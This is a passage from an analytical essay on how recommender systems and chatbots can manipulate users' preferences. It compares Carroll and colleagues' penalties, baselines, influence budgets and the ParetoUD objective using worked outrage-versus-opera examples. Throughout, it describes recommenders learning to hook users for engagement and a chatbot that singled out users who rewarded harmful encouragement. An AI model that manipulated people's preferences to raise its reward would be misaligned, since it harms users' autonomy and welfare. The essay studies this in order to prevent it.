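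Σ E[xₜ·uₜ + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·nₜ]

where ν₁ = a/(1 − a − b) and ν₂ = b/(1 − a − b). A penalty for changing people is therefore equivalent to a bonus for showing them things they would have liked anyway. With a and b both equal to one third, all three terms count equally, as they did in the experiments.

In the three-day example, suppose the user would have stayed balanced without the recommender. Three days of the mixed feed get 15 actual clicks, and would get 15 under her initial preferences and 15 under her natural ones, for a total of 45. Three days of outrage get 21 actual clicks but would get only 9 under each of the other two sets of preferences, for a total of 39, so the mixed feed scores higher.

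The path-specific objective also uses the preferences a user would have had anyway, but it leaves out the extra clicks that come from changing her preferences. Carroll and colleagues count those clicks, so their penalty weakens the incentive to hook her without removing it. If a hooked user clicked on outrage more than 12 times a day instead of 9, the recommender would choose outrage despite the penalty. Engineers could raise the weights, but they would first have to know how many clicks hooked users produce.

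### A simulation in which changing users pays

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle. Items also have directions, and a user engages more with items closer to her taste. Most users start near 130°. Their tastes change by a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people choose convenient preferences. A user expects future recommendations to resemble the most common items in her current list, and her tastes drift towards ones that would let her enjoy those recommendations.

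The simulated users choose what they like more consistently when their tastes are near 80°, and even more so near 270°. More consistent users produce more engagement, so a recommender gains by shifting their tastes toward 270°. Carroll and colleagues chose this set-up so that a long-horizon system would manipulate preferences, and they acknowledge that real settings may not reward manipulation similarly. The simulation therefore tests whether the method can detect and reduce manipulation, not how often real recommenders manipulate people.

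With a random recommender, most users' preferences drifted to one of the two regions where users are predictable. The long-horizon recommender drove them to the other region. The myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less strongly. Its objective did not count later engagement, so a test for long-term incentives would have missed this effect.

The table gives each system's total engagement and what the same picks would have been worth to users with their initial or natural preferences.

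| | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Scored by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Scored by natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon system had the highest engagement and the lowest sum. The negative scores mean that its users chose things that, on average, they would have disliked if the system had not changed their preferences. The penalty raised the sum to 16.05 and kept preferences visibly closer both to where they started and to how they would have changed without the system.

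The high sum is limited evidence that users were better off, because the penalised system was trained to maximise it. It shows that the training worked, but it shows a benefit to users only if the sum is a good measure of their welfare. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the ordinary long-horizon system. It was even lower than with the simple myopic system, so a company would need some reason other than clicks to adopt the penalised one.

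Those results also assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the recommenders were trained on the learned model of users instead, the penalised system still reached a true sum of 15.52, against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the unpenalised system was 7.17, more than double the true figure. Its estimate for the penalised system, 15.15, was much more accurate. An engineer could therefore use such a model to choose between two systems, but a regulator who applied a pass mark of 7 to its estimates would have approved the unpenalised system too.

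The learned model's data also made natural shifts relatively easy to estimate, because half of the records came from a policy that showed users the random recommender's list 80% of the time. A platform that has always ranked by engagement would have little data of this kind and would have to guess how its users respond to feeds they have rarely seen.

### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the user's initial preferences. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to measure how far recommenders manipulate preferences. Carroll and colleagues object that the measure implicitly treats any significant change from a user's initial state as harmful, including changes that come from learning through a high-quality news recommender.

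A similar problem arises in research on side effects, which tries to stop AI systems from making changes that their task does not require. A system that has to keep the world close to its initial state has an incentive to reverse changes that people make. *Low impact agency* (2023) calls this the interference problem.

A random recommender avoids the interference problem because it lets people change, but it also changes them. In the three-day example, a feed chosen each day by a coin toss was not a neutral default for the path-specific objective, and it is no better as a baseline here. The table scores each feed by the clicks that users of the coin-toss recommender would give it:

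| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the baseline user is hooked | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Score of mixed feed | 5 | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| Score of outrage feed | 3 | 6 | 7.5 |

On day two, for example, outrage scores half of 3 plus half of 9, which is 6. The best plan is again one day of the mixed feed followed by two days of outrage. It scores 5 + 6 + 7.5 = 18.5 and hooks the real user.

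The full objective, which adds up all three scores, does not solve this:

| Plan | Actual clicks | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, mixed, mixed | 15 | 15 | 11.25 | 41.25 |
| Mixed, outrage, outrage | 17 | 11 | 18.5 | 46.5 |
| Outrage, outrage, outrage | 21 | 9 | 16.5 | 46.5 |

The two plans that hook her tie for first place. The mixed feed would rank first only if the engineers weighted her initial preferences more than about 2.3 times as heavily as each of the other terms, and that would bring back the interference problem.

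The coin toss exaggerates the effect, since a real random feed would show outrage only as often as it occurs among the available posts. But hooked users stay hooked in this example, so the chance of being hooked grows each day even if outrage is rare. If 5% of posts are outrage and the random feed shows one post a day, the baseline user has a 23% chance of being hooked by day six, which is enough for outrage to outscore the mixed feed from then on. The existing recommender also affects which posts are available, because people who want an audience have a reason to write whatever it promotes.

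Most research on social media uses a chronological feed as the baseline. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) had a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts with chronological feeds. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) makes the same comparison on X. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, but she may follow some of them because the recommender suggested them.

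Simulating a chronological feed can make this problem worse. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models both random and chronological feeds, but its data do not record who follows whom, so it counts a user as following any account she engaged with in the previous period. If the recommender had already led her to engage with accounts that post outrage, her simulated chronological feed would also be full of outrage, and the comparison would show little influence.

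Another option is to imagine the user with no recommender. She would presumably spend the time on something else, such as television or a rival app, which would also influence her. *To Recommend or Not* (2022) says it is challenging to model a world without recommenders credibly, and compares two models of how people would come across items in such a world. Carroll and colleagues accept that doing nothing is hard to define in practice, and conclude that designers should be especially cautious about influence where doing nothing is hardest to define.

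Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline was an "omniscient" user who could take in all the available content and decide for herself how her preferences would develop. They used random lists instead because nobody has data on such users. Random lists remove the recommender's control over what a user sees, but they do not give that control to her. In the three-day example, the two baselines favour opposite policies. A user who knew what a day of outrage would do to her might well choose the mixed feed every day, while the coin toss would probably hook her.

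The informed user is an attractive standard, but using it changes the criterion. To predict what she would choose, we have to work out what she would value if she knew everything relevant. That is close to asking what she would endorse on reflection, rather than estimating how she would in fact have changed.

### When the comparison begins

Engineers also have to decide when the baseline should start to differ from what really happened. Carroll and colleagues run the random recommender from the user's first day. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), starting the baseline this early can lead to offsetting, in which a system finishes its task and then undoes the result to return to the baseline. A recommender penalized for every difference between a user's beliefs and the baseline might inform her about an election, collect her clicks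 and then reduce its penalty by confusing her again.

Restarting the comparison at every step removes this incentive because the baseline includes everything the system has already done. But it ignores past harm, so the system keeps showing outrage to a user who is already hooked on it. Freezing the user's current state in a path-specific objective has the same problem.

Users would sometimes want a recommender to offset its earlier influence. If the feed accidentally got a user hooked, it would be good to undo that, but not to undo what she learned about an election. A comparison that starts on her first day encourages the system to undo both, while restarting the comparison every day removes the incentive to undo either.

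### When the natural course is a bad one

Even if we could estimate perfectly how someone's preferences would have changed without the recommender, that change might not have been good for them. Suppose a teenager's friends are drawing him into a violent movement, and he would have joined it without the recommender. If his feed showed him former members explaining why they left, and this changed his mind, the feed would count as manipulation under this criterion. Showing him the movement's own videos might hardly change the outcome, so it would count as harmless.

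Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing course includes addiction, discrimination or violence. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) makes a similar point about side effects, noting that a system judged against inaction faces no penalty for damage that would have happened anyway. For a car, the paper suggests that following the road might be a better baseline than inaction, but adds that such baselines are hard to define without reference to the task. Following the road is a safe baseline because people have already decided where cars should go, but there is no comparable agreement about how a person's politics should develop.

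Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, approve of penalising the wrong kind of shift but think random lists are a poor way to define natural shifts, because the definition ignores whether the user welcomes the change. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. Left alone, he may go on disliking them. A recipe site that gradually won him over would be doing what he wants, but the comparison with his natural course would count against it.

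Carroll and colleagues never said that all changes other than natural shifts are bad, so the comparison can be defended as a cautious default. That is reasonable in an audit, where a company can investigate a flagged system before rejecting it. It is less convincing in a training objective, because nobody investigates each recommendation during training, and the penalty applies to the mushrooms just as it does to the conspiracy videos. In their later work, Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that scoring by natural shifts gives up on helping people improve beyond those shifts and can still reward undesirable influence.

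### Limiting influence with a budget

Engineers could allow a limited amount of influence instead of penalising all of it. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (Huleihel and Refael, 2022) presents an early version of this approach, a statistical audit of how far a platform's filtering moves users' beliefs from those they would have formed under a fair selection of content. A platform fails if the difference exceeds a threshold. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen and Mądry, 2023) applies the comparison to feeds, requiring that a filtered feed contain similar information to what the user would have seen without filtering. This audit needs no private data about users and no model of their minds, but without these it can't detect whether a small difference between feeds has a large effect on someone.

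Kanwal and Tran turn the idea into a constraint on training. Let d be some measure of the distance between two states of a user's preferences, and π₀ the baseline policy. The influence at step t is the distance between the preferences expected under the recommender's policy π and those expected under the baseline:

Δₜ = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

The recommender may then maximise its estimate of the user's well-being, as long as it satisfies two limits:

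Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

Δₜ ≤ δ for every t

B is the total influence budget and δ is the limit for each step. A system could also maximise engagement within the same limits. The advantage over a penalty is that the limits hold however much reward the system could gain by exceeding them. If hooked users clicked on outrage 100 times a day, the penalised objective would favour hooking them, but the budget would still apply.

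Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on speed, but it limits Δₜ, which is the whole gap between the user and her baseline at step t, including any gap left over from earlier steps. If δ is 0.3 and her preferences drift from the baseline by 0.1 a day, the drift has to stop after three days. A speed limit would apply to the increase in the gap from one step to the next. The total also counts a lasting change again at every step, so over a long enough period even a small permanent change will use up the budget. The system would then have to move the user back towards the baseline, which is another case of offsetting.

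In the three-day example, let the distance be the difference in the chance of being hooked at the start of each day. The total influence of each plan depends heavily on the baseline:

| Plan | Clicks | Influence, if the baseline is always mixed | Influence, if the baseline is a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, mixed, mixed | 15 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Mixed, outrage, outrage | 17 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Outrage, outrage, outrage | 21 | 2 | 0.75 |

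With the always-mixed baseline, a total budget below 1 rules out both plans that are certain to hook the user. But a budget of 1 with the coin-toss baseline allows both plans and forbids the mixed feed, because keeping her balanced moves her further from that baseline than hooking her does.

Even with a good baseline, a limit on average influence lets a recommender influence some users heavily. Suppose the baseline is always mixed and B is 0.5. A recommender could give three quarters of its users the mixed feed and hook the other quarter on day one. The average influence would be 0.25 on each of the last two days, which exactly meets the budget, and the average number of clicks would rise from 15 to 16.5. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to single out the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement, so a recommender could plausibly concentrate its influence on the most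 profitable users.

Opposite changes can also cancel out when engineers average over users. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated feed made left-wing and right-wing users more partisan in opposite directions, so the average position on a left–right scale might hardly move. Setting a budget for each user would catch these changes. To stop the recommender from giving each user a 25% chance of getting hooked, engineers would also have to compare the full range of possible outcomes rather than the averages.

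Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline, but they suggest that the baseline should depend on the setting. For an educational system, it might be a human tutor instead of no intervention, so a system that picks maths exercises could change what its students know as much as a tutor would. This seems right for maths, where most people agree on what a good tutor does. For a political feed, the platform would have to name a person or institution whose influence on its users' opinions everyone accepts.

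## Whether a formal model can tell welcome from unwelcome influence

Even a good tutor's influence would count as manipulation under three of the four criteria, although most people roughly agree on what a good tutor may change in a pupil. A music tutor who gives a pupil a taste for opera does so on purpose, sells more lessons as a result, and leaves the pupil liking something she would otherwise have ignored. The table compares the tutor with three other cases where the criteria give different results.

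| Case | Bypasses or misuses reason | Incentive | Intention | Departure from natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recommender would gain by hooking users but has never learned how | No | Yes | No | No |
| A one-day recommender narrows its users' tastes as a side effect | Depends on the content | No | No | Yes |
| An app openly nags its user until she gives in and opens it | Yes, if pressure counts | Yes | Yes | No |
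| A tutor gives a pupil a taste for opera | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of this disagreement comes from using the criteria for different purposes. An engineer has reason to worry about the first recommender because the next round of training may lead it to get people hooked, even though its present users have nothing to complain about. The comparison with natural preferences misses the nag because the user likes the app no better than before. The tutor is a more serious problem because the three criteria that count her influence as manipulation seem plainly wrong.

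A criterion that also required harm would no longer count the tutor as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues treated harm as a separate question in 2023, and their example of organ donation shows why it is hard to answer. Changing the default on a donor form greatly increases registrations, because people tend to leave defaults alone. Many would call the result good, but one could also say that the change harms people by bypassing their judgement. A harm condition therefore needs a standard for telling good changes from bad ones, which a causal diagram does not provide.

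### Outrage relabelled as opera

Suppose a music app plays one listener either a mixed playlist or opera each day for three days. A newcomer clicks on 5 tracks from the mixed playlist and 3 from the opera. An opera lover clicks on 2 tracks from the mixed playlist and 9 from the opera. One day of opera permanently turns a newcomer into an opera lover.

These are the numbers from the three-day outrage example with new labels, so the calculations are the same. The app has an instrumental control incentive over the listener's taste and plays opera on day one to change it. A path-specific objective that treats her taste as delicate would favour the mixed playlist, as would the penalty for departing from natural preferences.

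But many people would be glad to have acquired a love of opera, and few to be hooked on outrage. The causal structure, the probabilities and the clicks are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only these can't tell the cases apart, even with more click data.

Carroll and colleagues made this argument in 2024 with a different pair of examples. One is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The other is Diana, who is lying on the sofa scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired she does not want nudges, but exercise energises her, and then she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she will be tired. The two examples have the same numbers:

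| | The system acts | The system does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at first, or Diana when tired | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist, or Diana when energised | 100 | −100 |

If the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no single rule that uses only these numbers and the effects of each action can give the correct result for both. An engineer could write a separate rule for each example, but a social media feed influences people's hobbies, travel plans and party politics at the same time, and nobody can write a rule in advance for every change it might cause.

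An obvious objection is that the model is incomplete. If something makes nudging Diana better than converting Bob, the engineers should have included it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this incompleteness, but they doubt that engineers could ever elicit everything relevant and express it as rewards. The objection is still a good one, because the relabelling shows only that clicks and causal structure are not enough, not whether a formal model with better inputs could succeed.

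### What the clicks leave out

One missing fact is how the change came about. The app might introduce opera with plot notes and a few famous arias, or it might disable the skip button. Of the four kinds of account, only those that define manipulation as misuse of reason include this information. They work less well for tastes than for beliefs, because people rarely come to love opera through argument and may only be able to discover what there is to like by hearing it.

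A listener may have agreed to be influenced, for example by asking the app to broaden her taste, but none of the four criteria requires such agreement. Even the hidden-influence account requires only that she be aware of the influence, and a user can be aware of repeated prompts she never agreed to.

A person's later opinion is not a reliable guide to whether an influence was welcome, because the influence itself may have produced that opinion, as with the brainwashed academic Beth. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses the same objection to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's proposal that a government may nudge people when the nudge makes them better off as judged by themselves. In a shorter essay with the same title, he gives the example of being nudged towards adopting a child. Adopting would change his values, so he would approve of the nudge afterwards. The opera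 lover and the hooked user may also approve because the influence changed their values.

Pettigrew instead looks for a way to combine the judgements of a person's different selves. In the three-day example, suppose the balanced self gets a weight of w and the hooked self gets 1 − w. The mixed feed then scores 15w + 6(1 − w) and outrage scores 9w + 27(1 − w), so the mixed feed wins only if w is above 7/9. Any weight high enough to protect the user from outrage would also keep the newcomer from opera. Treating the two cases differently would require a reason to give the hooked user's opinion less weight than the opera lover's.

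Immediate approval is an even poorer guide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might disempower people. They count someone as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her to rank economic needs above it, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

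Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had the potential to severely distort someone's beliefs. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who sent messages drafted by the chatbot later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A company that trained on thumbs-up ratings alone would have rewarded some of the conversations its users came to regret.

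The last missing fact is what else the user cares about. A music app's data would look the same whether an opera lover who clicks on nine tracks a day is happily filling her commute or missing her deadlines. The third part of Sharma and colleagues' definition covers this, since it compares what someone does with her values in general. Of the criteria in the opening table, only the versions of the first that depend on whether she acts against her better judgement come close to covering it.

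### Letting the reward function change

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 model at least makes it possible to state the problem precisely. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. Theirs, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has one for each *cognitive state* θ, which includes anything about a person that affects how she evaluates the system's actions. The person's cognitive state changes along with the rest of the world, according to the probabilities

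T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s is the external state and a is the system's action. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) is how a person in state θ would evaluate that action and its result. She can evaluate actions that the system takes while she is in some other state. For example, Bob at first hates the idea of seeing conspiracy theories even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist.

Treating θ as part of the external state and keeping a single reward function still requires a choice about whose preferences count, because the function has to evaluate each action from somebody's point of view. The natural choice is the point of view of the person as she is at that moment, which means that the preferences she has then are the ones that count.

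A policy is optimal for θ if it has the highest expected total of R_θ. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach. Bob's situation is ambiguous because his original self would want the system to always do nothing, while his later self would want it to always show him conspiracy theories.

The three-day example is also ambiguous if clicks measure what the user wants, because her balanced and hooked selves prefer different feeds. Her balanced self scores three days of the mixed feed at 15 and three days of outrage at 9, while her hooked self scores them at 6 and 27.

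Better measurement would sometimes remove the ambiguity. Suppose the platform asked users to rate each feed, and a hooked user who thought her scrolling was a waste of time rated the mixed feed 4 and the outrage feed 1. Both versions of her would then prefer the mixed feed. An opera lover would presumably still rate opera higher, so ratings could distinguish the two cases when clicks could not. But ratings would not help with a user who sees her new anger as righteous, because she would rate outrage highly too.

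### Eight answers to whose preferences count

In an ambiguous situation, engineers have to choose whose evaluations to maximise. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The last column of the table below shows each one applied to the three-day example, treating the mixed feed as inaction and clicks as the measure of preference.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | How it can fail | Feed chosen |
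|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Rewards turning her into someone easier to please | Outrage |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Ignores any objection she had beforehand | Outrage |
| Initial reward | Those she started with | Locks in old preferences | Mixed |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had under inaction | Gives up on improving on that course | Mixed |
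| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but they must develop as they would under inaction | May permit little except inaction | Mixed |
| Myopic reward | Her present ones, for one step only | Serves clickbait and cannot plan | Mixed |
| Privileged reward | Those that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose them | Either |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state she could reach | May permit only inaction | Mixed |

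With the opera labels, the objectives that led to the mixed feed also keep the listener from ever discovering opera, and those that led to outrage result in her discovering it. Only the privileged objective can lead to the mixed feed in one case and opera in the other, because its designers can favour the balanced user in the first and the opera lover in the second, which means they make the judgement that the model was supposed to supply.

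Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning already maximise real-time reward, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Carroll and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, maximising this reward favours changing people whenever the change is permanent and leads to a higher average reward than is possible without it. A hooked user gives 4 more clicks a day than a balanced one, so even if hooking her lost the recommender 100 clicks at the start, it would make up the loss after 25 more days.

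Maximizing real-time reward can also lead a system to influence a person in a way she opposes both before and after the influence. Suppose she values inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her original state, and values inaction at 25 and influence at 20 once the system has influenced her. She prefers inaction in both states. But three steps of inaction yield 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while two steps of influence followed by one of inaction yield 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Influence scores higher because the objective gives points from both states equal weight.

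That assumption is hard to defend. If Bob's original self knew how the totals worked, he could strengthen his objection from −100 to −1,000. His later self could raise his rating in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

The final reward objective is even more permissive. A system optimizing it would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist even if it had only one step, because Bob would approve afterward. Carroll and colleagues think standard chatbot training on human feedback resembles this objective, since people compare answers after reading them, when flattery may already have swayed them.

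Maximising initial reward can push someone into a life he will hate, even though it looks safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if an AI assistant motivated him to take it up. An assistant that maximised his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition. An assistant that maximised real-time reward would not push Derek into poetry, although that objective does very badly in Bob's case.

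It can also be hard to tell which objective a system is maximising. Suppose a video site always shows the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and engineers keep retraining the predictions on the sessions that result. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, this system converges on the policy that reinforcement learning over the full session would have found, even though it looks myopic because it chooses one video at a time.

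### Influence that every version of the user accepts

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids choosing between selves by requiring all of them to agree. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

where π₀ is inaction and EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged from θ. Among the policies that pass, the system must then choose one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for the rest.

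This criterion permits some influence. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could convince Taylor to do either. Taylor the future cook and Taylor the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The system is therefore allowed to encourage either career.

It permits no new plans in the three-day example. The balanced self scores the mixed feed at 15 and loses two clicks for each day of outrage, so only the plan that shows the mixed feed every day passes. Choosing at random does not help, because even a small chance of outrage lowers the expected score.

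That result depends entirely on treating the mixed feed as inaction. If the platform had shown outrage every day for years and called that inaction, the hooked self would score it at 27 and lose seven clicks for each mixed day. Only outrage every day would pass. When two selves rank the feeds in opposite orders, any change from the baseline leaves one of them worse off, so only what the platform was already doing passes the test.

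A user's selves can also agree on a policy that harms her. In the earlier variant where a balanced user clicks on outrage 6 times a day instead of 3, three days of outrage score 18 with her balanced self and 27 with her hooked self, against 15 and 6 for the mixed feed. Both selves favour outrage, so ParetoUD selects it and the recommender hooks her. Carroll and colleagues' guarantee that no self comes to harm holds only if the reward functions capture what each self cares about, and counting clicks doesn't capture that.

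### Acceptable instead of optimal

Carroll and colleagues suspect there may be no optimal policy when preferences change, but remain cautiously optimistic. People usually do an acceptable job of helping friends and children whose preferences are changing, without a theory of whose preferences count. Societies also hold elections despite proofs that no voting system can satisfy every reasonable requirement.

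Their own assessments give this reply some support. They worked out what each objective would do in five examples, including those of Bob, Diana and Derek, and marked how acceptable each result seemed to them. The constrained real-time objective produced acceptable or nearly acceptable results in all five. They marked leaving Diana on the sofa as roughly acceptable and were unsure about nudging her. The relabelling argument is therefore weaker than it first appears. A cautious rule can do something tolerable for both Bob and Diana, even though no rule can do what is best for both if he needs to be left alone and she needs a nudge.

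That might be enough for a feed, since failing to give a listener a taste for opera does not wrong her, but it is not enough for a maths tutor or a therapy chatbot, which people use because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues therefore see a trade-off between adding value cautiously, at the risk of favouring inaction, and making difficult judgements about which influence to allow.

Relaxing the unanimity test does not produce a rule for acceptable influence. Suppose the relaxed test let each self lose up to two clicks. The recommender could show one day of outrage, which is enough to hook the user, and the music app could play one day of opera, which is enough to win over the listener. The relaxed test would allow both changes, which the strict test forbids, because neither test uses any information that distinguishes one change from the other.

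### Judging how the change happened

Nora Ammann looks for the difference in the process by which values change. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, she argues that people's values are malleable, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect those changes. She concludes in her essay series, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement counts against the cautious objectives, because an app would also be at fault if it kept a listener from loving opera when she was already on her way to it.

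Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel has an inkling that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Unlike Elsa, Daniel directed his own change and could have stopped at any point. Ammann proposes self-determination, including the ability to correct course, as an important part of legitimacy, but not a complete account of it.

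Her hardest case is Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender serves a run of videos about it. Finley was not looking for jazz, and the recommender was probably optimizing for the company's profits, but nobody coerced Finley as the cult coerced Elsa. Ammann finds the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, which doesn't tell an engineer how to classify a kind of case that recommenders produce every day.

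The ability to correct course also needs qualification as a criterion, because people who set phone limits they cannot easily override have given up some of that ability on purpose, and the result seems entirely legitimate. Legitimacy may depend on whether they could have declined at the start, or on whether they understood what they were giving up.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) describes a more specific process, philosophical inquiry in the Socratic tradition, and contrasts it with rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for some purpose. It argues that inquiry is so far the only general model for changing people's views systematically while preserving their autonomy. This model could help a system that discusses politics with its user. It is less useful for a feed, which mostly chooses what people see without discussing it, and it offers little guidance on changes in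 taste, such as coming to like opera.

A formal model could include part of the process by recording what the user thinks beforehand about becoming a different kind of user. Suppose she would value becoming hooked on outrage at −10 and becoming an opera lover at +10. Scored by her initial preferences, three days of outrage get 9 − 10 = −1 and three days of opera get 9 + 10 = 19, while the mixed feed still gets 15. A system maximizing the same objective would now recommend opera and withhold outrage. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can express preferences of this kind only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one state to another.

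Most of the difficulty is then in getting those two numbers. Someone who has never enjoyed opera may have no idea what loving it would be worth to her. Asking her can also create the preference that the question is meant to measure. Brown imagines a frustrated lawyer who has never questioned her career until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. She comes to want to be a painter only by thinking about the question. A platform that asked its users what they would like to become would also be influencing them, though they would at least know about the question and could refuse to answer.

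### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Kanwal and Tran respond to ParetoUD, which they think would in practice often recommend doing nothing. Besides their influence budget, they propose four conditions on how a system may change people. *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and values. *Reflective endorsement* limits how much she ends up regretting the whole course of events. *Epistemic integrity* forbids the system from increasing the factual errors that shape her preferences. *Empowerment* requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

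Epistemic integrity is the most promising of these for telling outrage from opera. For each belief b that shapes the user's preferences, it requires that

E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ)

so her expected error must not increase. Misleading clips about political opponents would violate this, while opera and accurate reports of a scandal would not. It might even catch the forty accurate articles about heart disease, if they left a healthy woman overestimating her own risk. The platform would need to measure what she believes and know the truth, so the condition suits medical risks better than political disputes. It also offers no protection from a feed that hooks her without changing any factual belief.

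The other conditions are less decisive. Inner coherence would detect the hooked user who thinks she is wasting her time, but a feed could restore coherence by changing her values to match her habit. Reflective endorsement would not prevent this, because Kanwal and Tran measure her regret by the preferences she ends up with, as final reward does. They admit that their conditions are not uniquely correct, and that somebody still has to decide which changes count as improvements.

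Economists face the same gap when they compare someone's welfare under different preferences. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper on the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics, fills it with a "welfare selector", a rule for which of a person's preferences governs the comparison in each context. Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives serve much the same purpose. *Post-AGI Economies* also defines a "manipulation externality" as a preference shift that another agent induces strategically. This definition excludes accidental shifts, but it doesn't distinguish the music app that induces a love of opera from the outrage recommender that hooks its user, since both act strategically. A companion paper on the first theorem, also titled *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), objects to treating autonomy as just another thing people want, because autonomy is also a condition under which they form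 their preferences and so affects whether those preferences are a good guide to their welfare.

Data on how preferences change cannot show on its own whether an influence was welcome. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds signs that people's moral preferences shift over time for different reasons. A gradual shift may mean that someone is working out what she really thinks, in which case an AI system should follow her later answers. Other shifts may be noise or illegitimate change, which the system should discount. The paper concludes that deciding how to treat a change requires understanding the mechanism behind it.

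The problem grows when a system influences a whole population. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects that personalised assistants target a user's current inferred preferences, and so don't allow for changes in her or in society. If everyone uses the same music app, it may lead the listener's friends to love opera too, and their enthusiasm would then seem like an independent reason for her to try it.

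### What would settle the disagreement

Part of the dispute is empirical. Researchers could collect pairs of cases that match in clicks and causal structure but that most people judge differently, such as a user led to outrage and one led to opera. They could then measure other features of each case, such as whether the user's beliefs became less accurate, what she had agreed to, and how easily she could stop. If some combination of these features predicted people's judgements of new pairs, a formal model could use it to tell welcome from unwelcome influence. The model would also have to keep working after recommenders were trained against it, since a recommender that needs consent may learn to get it by nagging.

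A useful test would also include people who have already changed. Researchers could ask opera lovers and hooked users whether they approve of what happened to them, and whether they would recommend the same course to a friend who had not started. If most people in both groups approved but the groups differed on the recommendation, the second question might help tell welcome from unwelcome influence where the first does not. Researchers could also ask people both questions before the change, to see which answers stay stable.

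People would still disagree about some cases even with complete information. Suppose a feed gradually makes a user more religious by showing her accurate material that she is free to ignore, and she is later glad of the change. Her new friends may think she has become more independent, and her old friends may think the opposite. An engineer could not settle this disagreement by collecting more data about her. The platform could let each user decide in advance which changes she would accept, but she would also have to decide how easily she could alter those settings later.

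## What data on real users can show

A platform that let users decide in advance which changes to accept would still have to find out which changes its feed had caused. In the simulated feeds, the experimenters specified each user's preferences and how those preferences changed. A platform has only records of what people saw and did, and the same change in behaviour can have several causes.

### One rise in clicks, several explanations

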